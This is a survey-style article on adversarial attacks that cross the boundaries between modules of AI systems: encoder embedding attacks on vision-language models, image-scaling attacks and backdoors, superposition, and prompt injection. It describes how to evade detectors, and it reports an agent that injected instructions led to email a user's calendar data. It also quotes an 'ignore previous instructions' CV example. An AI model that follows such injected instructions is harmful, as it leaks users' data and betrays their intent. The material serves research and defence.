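# Adversarial attacks across the boundaries between learned modules

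## Learned modules, their interfaces and the attacker

Developers often build an AI system out of several neural networks, each trained for its own job, and connect them so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. A cross-module attack enters such a system at one part and does its damage in another, or works only because of how the parts interact. Each part may have passed its own tests, but the attacker chooses inputs for their effect on the whole system.

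A vision-language model, which can describe a camera's pictures in words, combines three neural networks. The image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A smaller network, the projector, converts the embedding into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model produces a description such as "a military tank".

The encoder is a module, meaning a part of the system with its own inputs, outputs and intended job. It is a learned module because its behaviour comes from training and no programmer wrote it down. Whatever passes from one module to the next is an interface. Here that is the embedding; in other systems it may be pixels, text or the hidden states inside a network. Modules connected so that one feeds another make a pipeline. If x is the picture, h the encoder and g everything after the encoder, the pipeline is

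f(x) = g(h(x)).

Any question the user types counts as part of g, which may itself contain several modules. g never receives x, so if two pictures have the same embedding, h(x) = h(x′), the language model cannot tell them apart, however capable it is and however different they look to a person.

### Why engineers build in modules

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed what programmers hoped to gain from modular design. Separate groups could work with little communication, one module could change drastically without changes to the others, and a newcomer could study the system one module at a time. A textbook that Parnas quoted added that modules could be tested independently before assembly.

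Parnas's example was a small indexing program, which he divided into modules in two ways. In the first design, each processing step was a module, and every module depended on how the lines of text were stored in memory, so a new storage format required changes to all of them. In the second, only one module depended on the storage format and the others called its functions, so the same change affected only that module. Parnas called the principle information hiding, meaning that an interface should reveal as little as possible of what goes on behind it.

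Vision-language models partly follow this plan. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) describes the usual recipe, in which developers train a projector to join a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model, generally leaving the language model frozen at first. Developers also reuse parts. For example, the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen model share one encoder. But an embedding is more like the storage format that all of Parnas's modules depended on than like a set of functions with stated meanings. If developers swap the encoder, they will normally need to retrain the projector.

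An abstraction is an interface that lets people ignore what lies behind it. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky calls an abstraction leaky when it fails to hide what lies behind it, and proposes the law that all "non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email reliably across the internet. TCP runs on top of IP, which may lose, scramble or reorder data, and hides this by checking what arrives and having the missing pieces sent again. Someone loading a web page can forget about IP until an overloaded network slows the page or a broken cable stops it from loading.

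The law rests on a handful of examples, and the words "to some degree" make it nearly impossible to refute. The leaks in the essay mostly just waste programmers' time, but an attacker could use a leak to make the system fail.

### Accidental faults and chosen faults

Security engineers have long distinguished between these two situations. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which must work despite random errors, with "Satan's computer", which must work while an intelligent adversary arranges the worst failure at the worst moment. The phrase "Satan's computer" comes from a paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham.

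Tests on ordinary inputs estimate the probability that f(x) fails when x comes from everyday use, but security depends on whether a failing x exists among the inputs an attacker can produce, and on how much work it takes to find one. Suppose f fails on one ordinary picture in a million. A camera that handles ten thousand pictures a day would meet such a picture about once in a hundred days, which its owner might reasonably accept. An attacker who has found one of these pictures can present it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100%.

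One way to find it is to try inputs blindly. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a language model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and gets a 98% chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 samples. If the probability were one in a million, an attacker would need roughly 700,000 tries for an even chance of success. That many pictures would be hard to show to a camera, but much easier to feed to a copy of the software.

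### How attackers find the input

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen to make a learned module or system fail. An attacker with a copy of the software can find such inputs much more effectively than by guessing, and for neural networks the search usually follows the gradient. The gradient of a score with respect to a picture shows, for each pixel, how strongly and in which direction the score would move if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the picture, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

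The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces adversarial inputs to work on simple classifiers, including spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004. It dates the gradient method to 2013, when two groups, led by Szegedy and Biggio, discovered it independently.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used it on the pipeline of encoder, projector and language model, with gradients from the encoder alone. In the targeted version of their attack, the attacker has a source picture x and an unrelated target picture t, and looks for an altered picture x′ that makes

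the mean squared difference between h(x′) and h(t)

as small as possible, while no pixel of x′ departs from x by more than a limit ε. The program computes the embedding, measures its distance from the target's, nudges the pixels in the direction that shrinks the distance, trims any change beyond ε, and repeats, fifty times in these experiments. The untargeted version drives h(x′) away from h(x), wherever that leads. Leaving the language model out of the calculation saves a good deal of computing, since the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the models they attacked.

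They tested both versions on four open models, using 1,000 random pairs of pictures for the targeted one, and had another language model compare the resulting descriptions. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.05, the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time on every model. At the same ε, the targeted attack, which tries to produce a chosen description, succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Larger changes to the picture raised the highest success rate only to 47%. In one example, the attack caused a model to describe a tank as an ambulance.

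Moving the embedding nearly always spoiled the sentence but usually did not control it. These are system-level results because the attack targeted h but its success was measured by the output of f.

### What the attacker can see, and what the defender has tried

A white-box attacker can see a module's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the outputs returned for the inputs they send. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further separates black-box attackers who receive the model's scores for each possible output from those who receive only the final text or label. In a pipeline, the attacker's access can differ from module to module. For example, Zini and colleagues needed white-box access to the encoder but no access to the language model's weights.

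Limiting an attacker to black-box access protects a system less than it might seem to, because of transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an input against one model or module, often an open one, and uses it against another. NIST describes a typical procedure in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and uses the result on the real target. Shared modules should make this easier. Zini and colleagues argue that an attacker could prepare images on an open encoder and use them on any system that contains it.

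An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows which defence it has to get past. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on agents that browse the web. An agent is a language model that can call tools or other agents to carry out a task. The attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that the model processes, in this case a pop-up and the page behind it. The non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses one fixed pop-up and page per attack. The adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the pages after each. In the transfer test, the attacker reuses pages tuned on another agent and never queries the target beforehand.

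Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attacker used to test it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed all twelve defences they examined, with attack success rates above 90% for most, although the majority had near-zero rates in their original evaluations.

### Reading an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. In a pipeline, this rate depends on whether one counts the failures of a single module or of the whole system. An attack that makes a car's pedestrian detector miss a pedestrian in 90% of frames has a module-level success rate of 90%, but that rate doesn't measure how often the car fails to brake.

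The definition of an attempt matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the new method sampled 392 answers per request and kept the most promising, while the older one had a single answer. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, an older open model, each request fifty times without any jailbreak, using a very random sampling setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

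Then there is the judge, often another language model. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α).

In a worked example from the same authors, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, but a judge that is right 80% of the time on each scores them at 60% and 46%. Judge error could also matter in the tank-and-ambulance experiment, where the targeted rate on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed near 2% however large the change to the picture. A judge that wrongly reported a match in one case out of fifty would produce the same figure even if no attack succeeded. The untargeted rates are too high for an error of that size to matter much.

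### From a guarantee about a part to a guarantee about the whole

A component guarantee is a proved or tested claim about one module, and a system guarantee is a claim about the whole system. A proof that the embedding h(x′) stays within δ of h(x) for every x′ within ε of x is a useful component guarantee about the encoder. It guarantees nothing about f unless someone also shows that g behaves acceptably on every embedding within δ of h(x), including embeddings that no ordinary picture produces. Both claims can be written as contracts, which state how a module behaves provided its inputs meet a stated assumption, so that the encoder's guarantee can be checked against the assumption g makes about its inputs.

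Most claims about learned modules are weaker than this. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs found in cryptography, and that developers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work. Exceptions include methods that certify that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. But even a sound claim about one module may not hold once the module is part of a larger system. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a review of systems built from several models, cites evidence that models designed to preserve privacy can leak data once developers deploy them beside other software.

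According to *FreqDoor* (2026), an attacker can target a vision-language model's encoder, its projector, its language model or the interaction between visual and textual input. Harm can cross from one module to another in four ways.

The simplest attack goes through the data passed from one module to the next. The attacker corrupts h(x), and g then processes the bad input as it normally would. For example, the language model fluently describes an ambulance that is not there.

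Another is joint optimisation, in which the attacker tunes one input against two or more modules at once. For example, a safety filter c may inspect each picture before the pipeline f can use it. The attacker then searches for a picture x′ that lowers a combined score, L₁(f(x′)) + λL₂(c(x′)), where L₁ is small when the pipeline fails, L₂ is small when the filter passes the picture, and λ sets the balance between them. The attack succeeds only if the picture both passes the filter and makes the pipeline fail. It is unclear whether a second module helps the defender. NIST notes studies in which models that combine images and text resisted some attacks, and others in which attackers succeeded by altering every kind of input together.

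Harm can also spread through shared resources that the design doesn't show. In the formula g(h(x)), g depends only on h(x), but on a real machine modules share memory, processors and software libraries, sometimes with other people's programs. Banerjee and colleagues sketch a chain in which a prompt injection triggers a bug in a library, the bug causes rapid repeated access to memory next to a model's weights, and the electrical disturbance flips bits in those weights, making the model misclassify its input. They offer this chain, which no arrow in the pipeline diagram represents, as an illustration of how known attacks could combine.

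The attacker's remaining route is to have data mistaken for trusted instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The module that fetches the CV works correctly and delivers the text exactly as the candidate wrote it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with queries that keep commands separate from data, so that the database never executes what a user types into a form. A language model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV without that separation, as one run of text from which it predicts what comes next.

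## Why boundaries between learned modules leak

Training determines most of what the interface between two learned modules means, and nobody writes it down, whereas programmers write down what may pass between ordinary modules and other software can enforce the rule. Attackers can exploit this in four ways, one of which relies on a recruiter's request being mixed with a candidate's CV. Similarly, the many things a single network represents at once can interfere with one another.

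### Nothing rejects a malformed value

Many programming languages have a type checker, a program that reports an error if, for example, code passes a customer's name to a function that takes a price. An embedding passes such a check if it has the right length and every entry is a number. Suppose an encoder turns pictures into lists of 1,000 numbers. Ordinary photographs produce only a tiny fraction of the possible lists, but the language model that receives the encoder's output will process any of them and write a fluent sentence. A text interface restricts its input even less, since practically any string of characters is valid.

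Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), drawing on their work at Google, observed in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems too often pass rich information around as bare numbers. They recommended that a prediction carry details of the model that produced it and of how other modules should use it. A bare 0.2, for example, could be a probability of 20%, or it could be the logarithm of the odds, which would mean a probability of 55%. A module that treats one as the other will run without an error message.

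Labels like these would catch an engineer's mistake but not an adversarial picture. The tank image that Zini and colleagues altered to pass as an ambulance went through the genuine encoder, so its embedding would have carried a correct label. Developers can add a test for unusual embeddings, but if that test is a learned module, the attacker can try to fool it too.

### The next module has seen only ordinary outputs

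Developers train a downstream module on the outputs the upstream module usually produces. The training data determines how the downstream module behaves on those outputs, but not on others.

Suppose the upstream module outputs two numbers, a and b, which are equal for every ordinary input, and the downstream module has to report their common value. It computes ua + vb, and any weights with u + v = 1 give the right answer on ordinary inputs. If an attacker finds an input that makes a = 1 and b = 0, the downstream module reports 0.5 when u = v = 0.5, but 10 when u = 10 and v = −9. No test on ordinary inputs can distinguish these two versions. In a case this simple, common training methods favour the smaller weights, even though both versions fit the data equally well. In a large network, it is much harder to know which version one has.

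Sculley and colleagues describe the same dependence without an attacker. If an upstream signal is badly calibrated, the model that uses it will probably adapt to the error. Suppose the upstream scores run 10% too high and the downstream model learns to discount them. If someone quietly corrects the scores, the downstream model keeps discounting them, so the correction makes the system worse. One remedy they suggest is to keep using a frozen copy of the old signal until engineers have checked the new one. This helps when a colleague updates the upstream module, but an attacker can shift the signal without changing the module, by choosing its inputs.

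### Gradients cross the boundary

If both modules in the pipeline f(x) = g(h(x)) are differentiable, the chain rule from calculus gives the gradient of the final score with respect to the picture:

J(x)ᵀ ∇g(h(x)).

Here ∇g shows how the score responds to each entry of the embedding, and J(x) is a table of how each entry of the embedding responds to each pixel. The attacker uses ∇g to find which change to the embedding would do the most damage, and J(x) to convert it into a change to the picture. Developers need the same kind of calculation to train a projector in front of a frozen language model, because they send gradients back through the language model.

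Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out a simple case exactly. Their encoder multiplies the input by a matrix W, and a second module scores each class c by taking the dot product of the embedding with a vector w_c. An attacker wants to raise the score of class k relative to class j with a change δ of limited length. That change moves the difference between the scores by

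δ · Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

which is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wᵀ(w_k − w_j). The second module thus determines the damaging direction in the embedding, and the encoder's own weights carry it back to the input.

Some boundaries have no useful gradient, which makes attacks less precise but doesn't rule them out. For example, a language model that writes a message for another model chooses between separate words, so its output can't change gradually. Attackers can instead make small changes to the input and observe how the output changes. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on their largest toy network and measured how closely the attacks matched the theoretical optimum, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Attacks that used true gradients scored 0.97, attacks that estimated the gradient from small trial changes scored 0.79, and a search that used only the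 output scores reached 0.55.

### Instructions and data share a channel

Text interfaces are also vulnerable because a language model has no separate input for instructions. The job candidate's CV exploited this. Developers mark where the user's request ends and the fetched text begins, and they train models to treat the two differently. But the markers are part of the same input, and the model follows them only as far as its training has taught it to. On text unlike anything in training, its behaviour is as undetermined as that of the module with inputs a and b.

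The fix for databases works on any text because ordinary program code enforces the separation. Some defences for agents try to regain this guarantee by enforcing the separation outside the language model. Images have the same problem, since a typical vision-language model places the image's converted embedding in the same sequence as the user's words.

### Changing anything changes everything

Parnas's information hiding works when engineers can state what a module does without saying how. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning erodes module boundaries, because engineers use it precisely when they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on data.

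"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes one way that boundaries leak, which it calls entanglement and sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the usual values of one input to a model change, retraining may also change the weights on all the other inputs. Adding or removing an input, selecting different training data or adjusting a learning setting may have the same effect.

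Because of entanglement, improving one model can make the whole system worse. Engineers often average several models because their errors differ and partly cancel out. If one model improves but its remaining errors become more like those of the others, the average may get worse. Engineers also build correction models, which adjust an existing model's output for a slightly different task. When they stack several of these, improving any one of them can harm the whole system.

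Some connections between modules don't appear on any diagram. A team may read another team's predictions from a log file without telling anyone. Two systems can also influence each other through the outside world. For instance, if one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, a change to either alters what visitors click on, and therefore what the other system learns.

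Sculley and colleagues were writing about maintenance costs, not attacks, and their evidence is engineering experience rather than measurements. "Changing anything changes everything" mainly describes what happens when engineers alter or retrain a system. An attacker who sends an adversarial picture doesn't change any weights, so the principle matters more for repairs than for attacks. A developer who retrains an encoder to resist attacks will also change the embeddings of ordinary pictures, and will need to retest, and perhaps retrain, everything downstream.

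### Looking for modules inside one network

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used learned weight masks to test whether a network trained as a whole develops clean internal boundaries by itself. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained an on/off switch for each weight while the network did only part of its original job. A penalty pushed the switches towards "off", so the weights that stayed on were roughly those needed for that part of the job.

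In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output only the last two digits of the result. An extra input specified the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the middle, so the network had partly separated the operations. When a simple feedforward network received the mask for one operation and an input specifying the other, it tended to perform the operation that the mask had preserved.

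Other networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They learned two adders, where a programmer would write one and call it twice. With the weights for the first sum switched off, an LSTM (a network that processes its input in steps) got the second sum right 100% of the time and the first 2% of the time. For a feedforward network, the figures were 94% and 20%. Whether the networks shared weights between operations depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike.

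Csordás and colleagues found weights that served mainly one class in the image classifiers they examined. When they removed the weights for airplanes, the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

So these networks contained something like modules, but not reusable ones that an engineer could check once and trust everywhere. Testing a + b would reveal little about c + d, even though both are addition. The main experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and none involved an attack.

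### More features than dimensions

A layer's outputs can be as entangled as its weights. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of the layer's outputs, and measure its strength by taking the dot product of the output with that direction. A layer with two outputs can have only two directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap.

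Take three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The dot product of v₁ with itself is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5. A push of 1 along the first feature therefore raises its own reading by 1 and moves each of the others by −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the reading of the first is

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

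This does no harm when only one feature is present. The readings are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct answer. Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs, but an attacker can choose an input that contains many of them.

Suppose the first feature stands for a pedestrian, and the next module brakes when its reading of that feature exceeds 0.6. The attacker adds 0.5 of each of the other two features, which lowers the reading from 1 to 0.5. The car doesn't brake, although the pedestrian feature is as strong as before.

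The damage this does depends on how the features are arranged and how the next module uses them. If the module picks the largest reading, the attack fails, because each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the total of all three, so the strongest feature always has the largest reading. A less even arrangement loses this protection. For example, if the first two features are at right angles and the third is halfway between them, an input with the first at 1, the second at 0.9 and the third absent gives the third the largest reading, about 1.34.

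In a wide layer each overlap may be small, but the effects add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes an attacker who pushes many features slightly, all in the direction that moves one target. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, pushing each of them by 0.05 moves the target's reading by 0.5.

Such crowding is common. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, sorts images into 1,000 classes using a layer of 512 numbers, and that the language model Llama 3 8B predicts which of more than 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) comes next using 4,096 numbers. An embedding passed between modules has a fixed length too, so its features probably have to be crowded as well.

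### Tests of the link between superposition and attacks

Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Networks represented more features when each feature was rarer in the data, so the researchers could control superposition by varying rarity. They then attacked each network by perturbing its inputs by about 10% of the average input's size. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 in one version of the attack. However, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

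They also tested the reverse direction. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones, reduced the number of features per dimension. In real image classifiers they could neither set the amount of superposition nor count features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust versions of ResNet-18, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that nobody tested for one.

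Stevinson and colleagues used a toy task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after every attack and distinguish a mistake by the network from an input whose class had changed. The network had to pass its evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. The attacks closely followed the direction Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), with similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features settled at right angles to each other and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the layer held at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

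The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently when the evidence for different classes was independent, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When certain classes tended to appear together in the data, the arrangements nearly matched and the rate rose to 98%.

The results for real images are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final step of a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, and trained it on a dataset with ten classes. They used the overlaps in the final step to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining eight. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

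But the classifier with ten dimensions was hardly safer. The average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12 as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these accuracies as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The results also suggest that overlap in this layer is not the main reason such classifiers fail, although there may be overlap in earlier layers too. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

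*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features in image classifiers before and after adversarial training, again with sparse autoencoders. The number rose on easy two-class tasks, sometimes doubling, and fell by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. The estimates depend on how well the autoencoders work, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using them for comparisons, not as literal counts. Still, some networks became more robust while apparently representing more features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the toy experiments link shared directions to vulnerability, but that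 how common this mechanism is in general deep networks remains unresolved.

The attacks in both studies targeted single networks, not a boundary between separately trained modules. Applying the results to an embedding that joins an encoder to a language model is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

### Fragile features of the data

A rival explanation is that the cause lies in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that datasets contain non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the right answer but that a small change to the input can destroy or reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy rewards it for using them.

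In their best-known experiment, they altered each picture slightly so that a trained network put it in the wrong class, labelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the results. A picture of a dog labelled "cat" still looked like a dog to a person, yet the new network learned to classify ordinary pictures. The alterations must therefore have contained information useful for recognising real cats.

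This account explains why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data will learn the same fragile patterns. It doesn't explain how a network stores those patterns or predict the exact change that will fool it. Superposition can be used to predict that change, at least in toy networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the mislabelled pictures, because the alterations would contain interfering mixtures of useful features, but they didn't test this.

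Neither account seems complete. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, every input number was real evidence for its class, so the data contained no fragile patterns, yet attacks succeeded once the layer was crowded. The vision transformers, however, stayed vulnerable even when their final layer had plenty of room, which fragile patterns could explain.

The two may also work together. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to share the layer. With the sparsest data, ordinary training kept all 100. But the strong features were 30 times as large, so an attack of a given size was bound to hurt the weak ones more, and the design partly determined the result. *Adversarial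 Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are less cleanly divided in real networks, where some non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the ones that robust features use.

Some attacks may not use any feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as apparent blind spots in one set of weights. Replacing the encoder in a pipeline with another one trained on similar pictures could remove such a blind spot, but the new encoder would probably learn the same fragile patterns from the data as the old one.

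## Attacks through preprocessing and shared encoders

Ordinary software usually processes an image before it reaches a neural network. Many image classifiers accept only 224-by-224-pixel images, so a scaler, a module with no learned weights, shrinks each photograph first. The scaler can work as intended and still give the network a different picture from the one a person saw.

### How a picture changes when it shrinks

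The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies pixels from a regular grid and discards the rest. Shrinking a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps one pixel from each four-by-four block, or 50,176 out of 802,816. An attacker who changes only those pixels, 6.25% of the picture, controls everything the network receives.

Suppose an attacker starts with a block of sixteen white pixels (value 1) and changes the one the scaler will keep to black (value 0). The block's average falls only to 15/16, about 0.94, so at full size it looks very slightly grey. After shrinking, it is a single black pixel. By setting the kept pixel in every block, the attacker can place a complete small picture inside the large one.

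Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, set out the attacker's two conditions. If S is the original picture, A the altered one and T the picture that the attacker wants the network to receive, then

scale(A) must match T, and A must look like S.

The attacker searches for the change Δ with the smallest sum of squares such that every pixel of scale(S + Δ) is within a small tolerance of T. These scalers compute weighted sums of pixels, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem without gradients from the network.

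Other scaling methods read more pixels but weight them unevenly. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, bilinear scaling reads at most four pixels for each one it produces, so shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height leaves at least three quarters of its pixels unused. Quiring and colleagues traced the attacks to this uneven weighting. The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size. The common libraries offer few options, and the attacker can find out which one the system uses by sending it test pictures.

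Making the network more robust doesn't help. If the scaler turns a cat into a dog, a perfect classifier will correctly answer "dog".

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, applied the method to training data. They planted a backdoor, a pattern that makes the trained network choose the attacker's class, and used scaling to hide the pattern from anyone checking the full-size pictures. With 5% of the training pictures altered, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the pattern did not lower the success rate.

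### Catching the altered pixels

The altered pixels lie on a regular grid, so they leave peaks at predictable places in the picture's frequency spectrum, which measures how strongly patterns repeat at each spacing. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) presents detectors that look for these peaks. The best accuracy was 100% when the attacker had replaced the whole picture and 90% when the attacker had changed only a small corner.

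The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because half the test pictures were harmless and guessing would have scored 50%. With false alarms at about 1%, 90% accuracy means the detector caught roughly 81% of the attacks. The best method that compared pixels directly was 76% accurate on small changes, so it caught just over half of the attacks.

Adaptive attackers could defeat the frequency detectors by adding false peaks to the spectrum. This cut the accuracy of the previously perfect detector to 62%, while 99% of the attacks still worked, although the pictures lost some brightness and contrast. Another detector repairs each suspicious pixel from its neighbours and compares the result with the original. Quiring and colleagues argue that to evade this detector, an attacker would also have to alter the neighbours, which would make the attack visible. They base this on earlier tests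 of the repair filters, and they accept that a backdoor spread over several areas might escape the version of the detector designed for small changes.

### Hidden instructions in deployed products

When the next module is a vision-language model, the hidden picture can contain written instructions. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security firm used this to steal data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and shrinking it made the instructions legible. The model followed them and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker through the automation service Zapier. The firm had used Zapier's default configuration, which approved every tool call without asking the user.

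The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and an agent called Genspark. To identify each product's scaler, the researchers sent it images of checkerboards, circles and stripes and studied the distortions. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong.

Trail of Bits gave no success rates. *Chameleon* (2025) reports 87–91% success for a scaling attack that adapts to the model's replies. The attack needs about 13 to 16 queries and no access to weights.

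In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to hide written instructions in busy scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. An attack counted as successful only if the model failed to report the instruction in a 512-pixel picture but reported it in a shrunken copy. Across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, the average success rate was 59% for copies 64 pixels wide, 18% at 128, 7% at 224 and 6% at 336.

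The researchers shrank the pictures themselves, and few real products are likely to shrink a picture to 64 pixels, so these rates don't show how often products would reveal the text. An agent may also read the instruction without obeying it. When Zhao and colleagues put their pictures on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction in 68% of runs, compared with 37% for the baseline, but took a harmful action in only 4%, compared with 2.3% for the baseline.

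### Attacking the scaler and the classifier together

The repair filters work well against a hidden picture. Quiring and colleagues claimed in 2020 that their filter defence stopped every variant of the scaling attack. But an attacker doesn't need to hide a whole picture if a much smaller change will make the classifier fail.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) shows how a black-box attacker can hide an adversarial change in a picture that is scaled down before classification. The attacker sees only the final label. Attackers in this position add random noise to a picture and use whether the label changes to estimate which direction leads to a mistake. On a large picture, most of that noise is wasted. If a nearest-neighbour scaler shrinks each side by a factor of three, eight of every nine noisy pixels never reach the classifier. Gao and colleagues instead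 generated the noise at the small size and worked backwards through the scaler to find a matching change to the large picture.

This also makes the change harder to see, because with the same scaler, the large picture needs no more total change than the small one, and that change can be spread over nine times as many pixels.

The attack still benefited from the scaler under four of the five defences Gao and colleagues tried. The exception was a filter that replaces each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. One of the other four was a median filter, which replaces a pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It slows the attacker's search because a median ignores extremes. In the list 1, 2, 3, for example, raising the 2 can't lift the median above 3. Gao and colleagues got around this by using a smoother average when they estimated the gradient. They also demonstrated the problem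 on a commercial image-analysis service.

Quiring and colleagues' claim can still hold for the attack they defined, in which the scaler's output must match a chosen image. That guarantee covers only the scaler, whereas Gao and colleagues attacked the whole system.

### One encoder in many systems

Even with a perfect scaler, an attacker can target the encoder behind it, as Zini and colleagues did when they made a model describe a tank as an ambulance. In the pipeline g(h(x)), the attacker looks for a small change d that brings h(x + d) close to h(t), the embedding of a target picture t. This requires no access to g, and an exact match would fool every possible g.

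In practice some distance remains, and its effect depends on g. If g's output can change by at most L per unit of distance, a remaining distance of δ changes the output by at most Lδ. An attacker who can't see g doesn't know L, so they can't be sure the remaining distance is small enough for the attack to work.

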